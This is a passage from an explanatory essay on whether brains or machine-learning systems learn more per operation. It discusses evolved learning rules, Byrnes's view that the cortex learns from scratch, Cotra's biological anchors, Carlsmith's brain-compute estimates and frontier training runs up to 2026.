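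Older experiments were smaller. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) describes one in which Hebbian learning and evolution together did better than either alone. In the 1990s, Jonathan Baxter evolved networks whose connections were either fixed or could switch between +1 and −1 based only on the activity at their two ends. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes that work and was added to an online archive decades after it was done. The paper argues that if such networks capture the essentials of animal brains, simulated evolution might produce one that can learn.

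Evolution can also find the learning rule itself. According to the survey *Born to Learn* (2017), David Chalmers evolved learning rules for networks that received a teaching signal, and 20% of the runs produced the delta rule. This rule changes each weight in proportion to its input times the output error, which is gradient descent for a single layer. The result supports Hinton's argument that evolution would have favored gradients, but Chalmers supplied the error signal, and a single layer avoids the hard part of credit assignment.

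Nobody appears to have compared a local rule with backpropagation from the same evolved, compressed starting point on a large task. Existing experiments show that evolution can make local learning useful, but not how much of the gap with backpropagation it closes.

### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Steven Byrnes thinks evolution supplied much less of what the cortex knows. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026), he proposes that over 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out producing signals that are no use to the animal and becomes useful only through learning, which may begin in the womb.

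He doesn't mean that the cortex is a blank slate, since the genome still specifies its learning algorithm, its large-scale wiring, and how fast different areas learn at different ages. Innate signals can also train it. In his made-up example, a bird's brainstem can recognize a good song but has no instructions for singing one, so another part of the brain learns to sing it by trial and error.

Byrnes objects mainly that Zador treats the brain as a single unit. Innate behaviour can come from the brainstem and hypothalamus while the cortex learns from scratch. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. The innate abilities of the colt and the spider are therefore little evidence about the cortex.

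He gives several reasons for thinking the cortex starts out useless. Its areas look alike but do very different things, which makes sense if they run a similar algorithm on different inputs. Some researchers also attribute newborns' movements mainly to the brainstem. Many circuits contain large numbers of tiny granule cells that seem to mix their inputs at random. Even genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the equivalent circuit, so the meaning of its signals can't be built in advance into the cells that receive them.

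The evidence from newborns is the hardest to interpret. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and experimenters often can't tell which part of the brain produced a behaviour. Byrnes says he is confident in the idea mostly because it has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is difficult for others to check.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) uses genetic atlases of the mouse brain to support the contrast in cell types that Marblestone cited. In the cortex and other learning areas, more neurons mostly means more copies of the same types. The paper suggests that this is how the human lineage could double the size of its cortex relative to chimpanzees in 6 million years, since copying a module takes little new genetic information. But a repeated module could still be useful from birth, so the atlases don't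 rule out innate ability in the cortex.

Like Byrnes, Zador thinks the cortex may consist of copies of one basic circuit, and by his arithmetic the genome can't encode a cortex's trained weights. They disagree about whether evolved wiring rules make the cortex useful before it learns anything. If Byrnes is right, evolution can compensate for a weak learning rule in the cortex only through the cortex's design, teaching signals and learning rates.

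The granule cells may be one such design. Byrnes suggests that mixing inputs in a huge number of random ways, then training only the next layer, gives some of the benefit of an extra learned layer without sending errors through it. The design uses a very large number of cells in place of accurate credit assignment. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of the brain's neurons. But training only the top layer worked poorly in the language-model experiments, so the approach may not be enough for the most complex tasks.

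### Skills too new to have evolved

People also learn things their ancestors never did, such as reading, programming and higher mathematics. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, used this to argue that the brain may have a better learning method. He was speaking in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). According to saanyaojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he accepted that evolution could explain vision and movement, but not how quickly people learn mathematics, programming or driving. He concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

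The argument rules out wiring that evolved for programming, but it leaves two other explanations. Evolution may have given the cortex a design that suits many tasks, including new ones, without giving it a better way of assigning credit. A student also starts with perhaps 20 years of experience with language, objects, plans and other people's explanations, so the hours spent on a programming course are only the last stage of a much longer training.

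Hinton made a related point at the 2023 MIT panel, which CBMM recorded. He said people had concluded that brains need much less data by comparing how an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network learn from a few examples. If the undergraduate is compared with a large language model instead, he said, "there's not nearly so much difference". The undergraduate has a "very, very rich prior", and a digital system can have one too.

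His comparison weakens the claim that people must have a better learning rule, but it doesn't show that their rule is worse. When a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, its weights don't change. It uses abilities it learned earlier through backpropagation, from far more text than any student reads. How many operations each learner needed to acquire its prior is a separate question.

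Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, argues that the usual way of training networks from a blank start builds in the assumption that knowledge comes from experience, instead of testing it. He proposes simulating the evolutionary pressures on the mind and then letting the resulting networks learn. If evolution were the main reason people learn new skills quickly, networks that evolved on some kinds of task should also learn unfamiliar kinds faster.

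### Counting evolution's share of the work

Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning over generations and learning within a lifetime as an inner loop. Training an artificial network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe it as accurately as "supervised learning". A comparison that counts only the operations in an animal's lifetime leaves out the outer loop.

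Midler and Vazquez's experiment shows how much a network's starting point can matter. They trained a hundred networks for 100 passes in each of 4,000 generations, or 40 million passes in total. The evolved network and the randomly initialised one both learned by backpropagation, so the difference between them comes entirely from their starting points.

| What the count includes | Passes through the data per learner |
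|---|---|
| Random start | 1,597 |
| Evolved start, final learning only | 148 |
| Evolved start, with one learner charged for all of evolution | about 40 million |
| Evolved start, with a million learners sharing that cost | about 190 |

The evolved network's learning rule looks almost eleven times as efficient if only the final learning is counted. It looks about 25,000 times less efficient if all the computation used in evolution is attributed to a single learner. In this experiment, the savings in learning make up for the computation used in evolution once about 28,000 learners have used the evolved network.

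A human lifetime's operations therefore understate the computation needed to produce a person's abilities from nothing. This matters for the lifetime anchor, which uses those operations to estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI. But adding every operation that evolution performed would overstate the computation needed. Shuvaev and colleagues describe evolution as slow and inefficient because it doesn't use gradients, and evolution was also shaping immune systems, muscles and other traits that help animals survive. Engineers might find equally useful wiring rules with far less computation.

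Machine learning also has an outer loop, in which researchers try many designs, learning rates and training methods before a successful run. The final run's operation count leaves those experiments out. Machines also pass on much more information from one generation to the next. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds about 2,700 times as many bits as the human genome, and anyone who has a copy can continue training it without repeating the original run.

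## How do machine training and a human lifetime compare, operation for operation?

The operations in either outer loop, evolution's or the engineers', are hard to count. The inner loops are easier to compare, since they consist of the operations a brain performs while a child grows up and those a computer performs in one training run. Forecasters made this comparison to predict when AI would match people, and their prediction depends on whether machines or brains learn more per operation.

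### The biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), a system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained one, so she treated the human brain as proof that such a system is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making it. She made six estimates and weighted them. She then estimated when developers could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, and arrived at a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. The table gives the median of each estimate, assuming 2020 algorithms, from Epoch AI's summary, and its weight from *Biological Anchors*, Astral Codex Ten's review of the report.

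| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network that computes about as much per second as a brain | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | The same, with only as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
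| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a learner needs to tell whether a change has helped, and it ranges from seconds to years. Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said her model's answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

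### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor starts with a short calculation. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and growing up takes 10⁹ seconds, or nearly 32 years, the total is

10¹⁵ · 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra then multiplied this by 1,000 to get 10²⁷, because she expected a machine to use its operations less efficiently than a brain. She also removed the lowest values, which experience up to 2020 seemed to rule out, and this raised the median to about 10²⁸.

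*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), by Steven Byrnes, quotes her two main reasons for giving the anchor only 5%. First, the anchor didn't fit the way neural networks were scaling. Second, she thought it could most plausibly be right if a transformative model needed only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP for each second of experience, at least a thousand times less than a brain, and could learn from feedback that arrived within ten seconds. Needing so little computation would make engineers' designs much more efficient than evolution's. Learning from such quick feedback seemed unlikely to be enough, because the model might need abilities whose benefits appear only over long periods.

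Second, if the anchor were right, someone should already have built transformative AI. Training DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP in 2019. Even with the thousandfold penalty, the anchor implied a substantial chance that a smaller training run could have produced transformative AI, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Several companies could have spent that much, but none had produced such a model.

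Cotra justified the penalty of 1,000 partly on the grounds that many models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also compared human technology with its natural counterparts, and found that the technology typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. She thought a lifetime of learning was more like making something than running it. For running a finished model, she used a penalty of only ten, budgeting 10¹⁶ FLOP per second compared with her figure of 10¹⁵ for the brain.

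In a comment reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph reports that Cotra rated the algorithms of 2020 as about 300 times worse than the brain, with a range from 30 to 3,000. He objects that her reference points included dialysis machines compared with kidneys, solar panels compared with leaves, and the operations per watt of a graphics chip. Most of these have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have led to a similar rating 20 years earlier or later.

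### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes, who thinks the cortex learns from scratch, argues that the anchor should be taken more seriously. He assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep neural networks and that nobody has worked out yet. He doesn't fully believe this, but if it is true, Cotra's two reasons no longer hold. The scaling laws of neural networks needn't apply to a different algorithm, and no company could have run an algorithm that nobody knew. He considers it plausible (a probability above about 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million once researchers understood the algorithm.

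He also thinks the penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is already an estimate of what a computer would need. Chips that perform perhaps 5 billion FLOP per joule would draw 200 kilowatts to run at that rate, 10,000 times a brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 on the grounds that artefacts are less efficient than organisms would be like predicting that the simulation needs 200 megawatts.

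He thinks the factor should be far below 1, because a program could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. He gives the example of 30 neurons wired to send a wave of activity around a loop forever. Simulating them takes a lot of arithmetic, but one line of code that computes a sine could produce the same rhythm.

The charge of double counting is fair for the comparisons with kidneys and leaves, but weaker against the point about data. If a network needs a thousand times as many examples as a person and spends as many operations on each, it learns a thousand times less per operation, whatever hardware it runs on. Byrnes's low factor describes a machine that uses the brain's learning method, so it can't show whether backpropagation is better or worse than that method.

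### How well do we know the brain's figure?

The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and his main method counts the spikes that reach synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives roughly 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and he allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match a brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

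More detailed models of single neurons give much higher figures. In one study, researchers needed a seven-layer network to predict the output of one simulated cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimated that running such a network for every neuron in a brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. He gave this estimate little weight, partly because a smaller network might have done as well, and predicting a neuron's output exactly may require far more arithmetic than performing the neuron's function.

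These are estimates of how much computation would be enough to replace a brain, given the right software. They don't assume that neurons do anything like floating-point arithmetic, and the most efficient replacement might need much less. A lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore a very uncertain conversion from brain activity to computer operations.

### What learning adds to the bill

Carlsmith also asked how many extra operations a brain needs to learn. He collected examples of learning rules and, with help from his experts, estimated how many operations each would take.

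| Learning rule | Operations | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rules | 3 to 5 FLOP per synaptic update | Anthony Zador expected the general outlines to be right |
| Synapses with several timescales | 2 to 30 times a network with one number per synapse | Some theorists think synapses must work this way |
| First-order gradient methods, such as backpropagation | About 2 times a network that doesn't learn | Barak Pearlmutter, Blake Richards and Konrad Kording favoured this range |
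| Second-order gradient methods, which also use curvature | Far more, growing steeply with network size | Paul Christiano thought it extremely implausible that brains do this |
| Node perturbation | Less than 2 times a network that doesn't learn | Richards thought people learn from less data than this would need |

The factor of two for gradient methods should be three, according to Epoch AI's count of the operations in a backward pass. The range for synapses with several timescales is very uncertain. When Kaplanis and colleagues gave each weight 30 extra variables, their program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

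Overall, Carlsmith guessed that learning takes 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, the same range he allowed for transmitting the signal. Two biological facts support a modest figure. Many of the changes involved in learning are slow. Adult mice, for example, gained and lost only 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry many synapses, over two weeks. Signalling also uses more than half of the neocortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else.

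With 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses each second, learning at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike adds 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 10⁹ seconds. This assumes that a synapse computes only when a spike arrives. If every synapse had to update its internal state every millisecond, even one operation per update would add 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period. The event-driven version of e-prop described earlier learned as well as the version that updated at every step, which is some evidence for the smaller count.

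All of these figures measure the computation needed to run a learning rule, not how much the rule learns. Node perturbation is among the rules in the table that need the least computation, but in the simple network that Werfel and colleagues analysed, it learned 25 times more slowly than gradient descent when there were 25 outputs. A brain that used node perturbation would perform nearly the same number of operations over a lifetime as one that followed exact gradients, but would learn much less.

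### If machines learn k times as much per operation

To bring learning into the anchor, let k be the amount a machine learns per operation divided by the amount a brain learns per operation. A machine that matches an adult then needs

10²⁴ / k

The next table gives the FLOP of training for three values of k and for the low, middle and high ends of Carlsmith's range.

| Brain's FLOP per second | k = 0.01 | k = 1 | k = 100 |
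|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 10²⁰ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |

The answers span eight orders of magnitude, four from the range of the brain's figure and four from the range of k. The value 10²⁴ appears three times, including once where the machine learns a hundred times less per operation than the brain and once where it learns a hundred times more. So even if a machine matched an adult after 10²⁴ FLOP of training, nobody could tell from that number alone which of the two learned more per operation.

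Cotra's penalty corresponds to k = 0.001, while Byrnes expects k to be well above 1 for a machine that runs the brain's algorithm. This disagreement matters less for forecasts than its size suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would make up a 100-fold shortfall in about three years and a 1,000-fold shortfall in a little over four.

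### Training runs in 2026

Frontier training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP several years ago. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models with the lifetime anchor.

| Model | Developer | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes, at 10²⁴ each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
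| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Grok 4's training run is the largest for which Epoch AI has a compute estimate. Developers often don't publish how much compute they use, and Epoch AI labels its figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra low-precision and its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. If the fivefold yearly growth continued after Grok 4's release in mid-2025, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 human lifetimes of computation.

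These models know far more facts than any person and answer most short questions in seconds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by February 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were making progress on tasks that take hours, and were close to doing a full day's work. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People are still better at carrying out projects that last months, and they learn to do so after far less reading.

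PaLM gives a rough upper limit on k for the algorithms of 2022. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, PaLM's training used 2.5 times as many operations as a human lifetime. PaLM still could not do most of what an educated adult can, so k was below 0.4. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, PaLM used only a fortieth of a lifetime's operations, and its shortcomings prove nothing about k.

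More computation doesn't reliably mean more ability either. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took less than a third as many operations to train. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that people didn't judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements other laboratories had made.

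### Does knowing more mean learning more per operation?

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 times as much knowledge as one person, in line with Hinton's rough estimate, and its training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ in a lifetime, training used 500 times as many operations as the person's brain and yielded twice as much knowledge per operation. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP per second, training used 50,000 times as many operations and yielded a fiftieth as much knowledge per operation. If the brain performs 10¹⁷, training used only five times as many operations and yielded 200 times as much knowledge per operation.

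The same chatbot could therefore be 50 times worse than a person or 200 times better. Like the comparison of knowledge per connection, the calculation leaves out most of what a brain learns besides facts.

Dividing knowledge by operations is also misleading because a network learns less from each additional operation than from the one before, which favours the person. By the exponent that Filipovich and colleagues fitted for backpropagation, 500 times as much computation lowers the loss by only about 36%. A very large run will therefore learn less per operation than a small one, even if both use the same learning rule. A fair comparison would have to count the operations a brain and a machine each need to reach the same level on the same task.

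### A thousandfold gain with the same learning rule

Machine learning has also become more efficient faster than Cotra's report assumed. She expected better algorithms to make each operation worth about 1.3 times as much as the year before. The actual figure was about 3 times, according to Astral Codex Ten, which used Epoch AI's data. Cotra had relied on a study of how quickly engineers reduced the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly easy score on image recognition, and progress turned out to be faster on harder tasks.

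A gain of 3 times a year compounds to about 730 times over six years, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 should achieve about as much as one of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have in 2020. At this rate, Cotra's 1,000-fold penalty disappears after a little more than six years, around the end of 2026. At the rate she assumed, it would have taken 26 years.

This does not show that machines match brains, because the penalty was a guess. Learning per operation rose several hundredfold through better network designs, data and training settings, while engineers computed exact gradients by backpropagation throughout this period. If brains and machines differ in k by a factor of 100 in either direction, the learning rule could explain all of that difference or very little of it.

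### Is the brain already near a limit?

In 2022, people who forecast AI progress discussed an argument that brains are close to the best learning machines that physics allows for their size and power. Most of the argument concerned energy, heat and the length of the brain's wiring, which affect learning per joule, and a smaller part concerned learning itself.

One claim was that brains and deep networks belong to the same broad class of efficiency, because an ideal learner's error falls as a power of the computation it uses, as a deep network's does. Efficiency can still differ a lot within that class, since backpropagation and direct feedback alignment both follow power laws but have very different exponents.

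DeepMind's AlphaZero seems to have needed roughly a hundred times as many games of Go as a professional to reach champion level. A professional might play 40,000 games in ten years. One argument credited AlphaZero with a similar number and concluded that machines had matched people in how much they learn from each game, but its arithmetic is wrong. The run it described had 100,000 updates on about 4,000 positions each, or 400 million positions, which is about 4 million games' worth. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related system, played about 5 million games against itself, according to Carlsmith. AlphaZero also evaluated many more imagined moves for each real one, so its disadvantage per operation could be larger or smaller than a hundredfold, depending on how much thinking a professional does between moves.

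The argument's proponent conceded a large gap between machines and people in learning language. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 100 billion words, while an older adult has heard or read perhaps 10 billion. Extrapolation suggested that a language model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to perform as well. The proponent attributed this partly to people's richer experience, since they learn what words refer to by seeing and handling things.

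Critics pointed out that if brains and deep networks perform about equally well on a task, that is only weak evidence that no other method would beat both. They also objected that measuring the brain by the hardware needed to imitate it makes the brain look efficient almost by definition, though the argument's proponent denied measuring it that way.

The objection most relevant to learning is that neurons are slow. They take around 10 milliseconds to pass a signal from one stage to the next, so a brain can't use an algorithm that needs a long sequence of steps, even one that takes few operations in total. Sending an error back through 100 layers one after another would take a neural circuit about a second, while a computer does it in a small fraction of that time. A brain could therefore be near the physical limit for a slow, highly parallel machine and still be unable to use a learning procedure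 that gets more from each operation.
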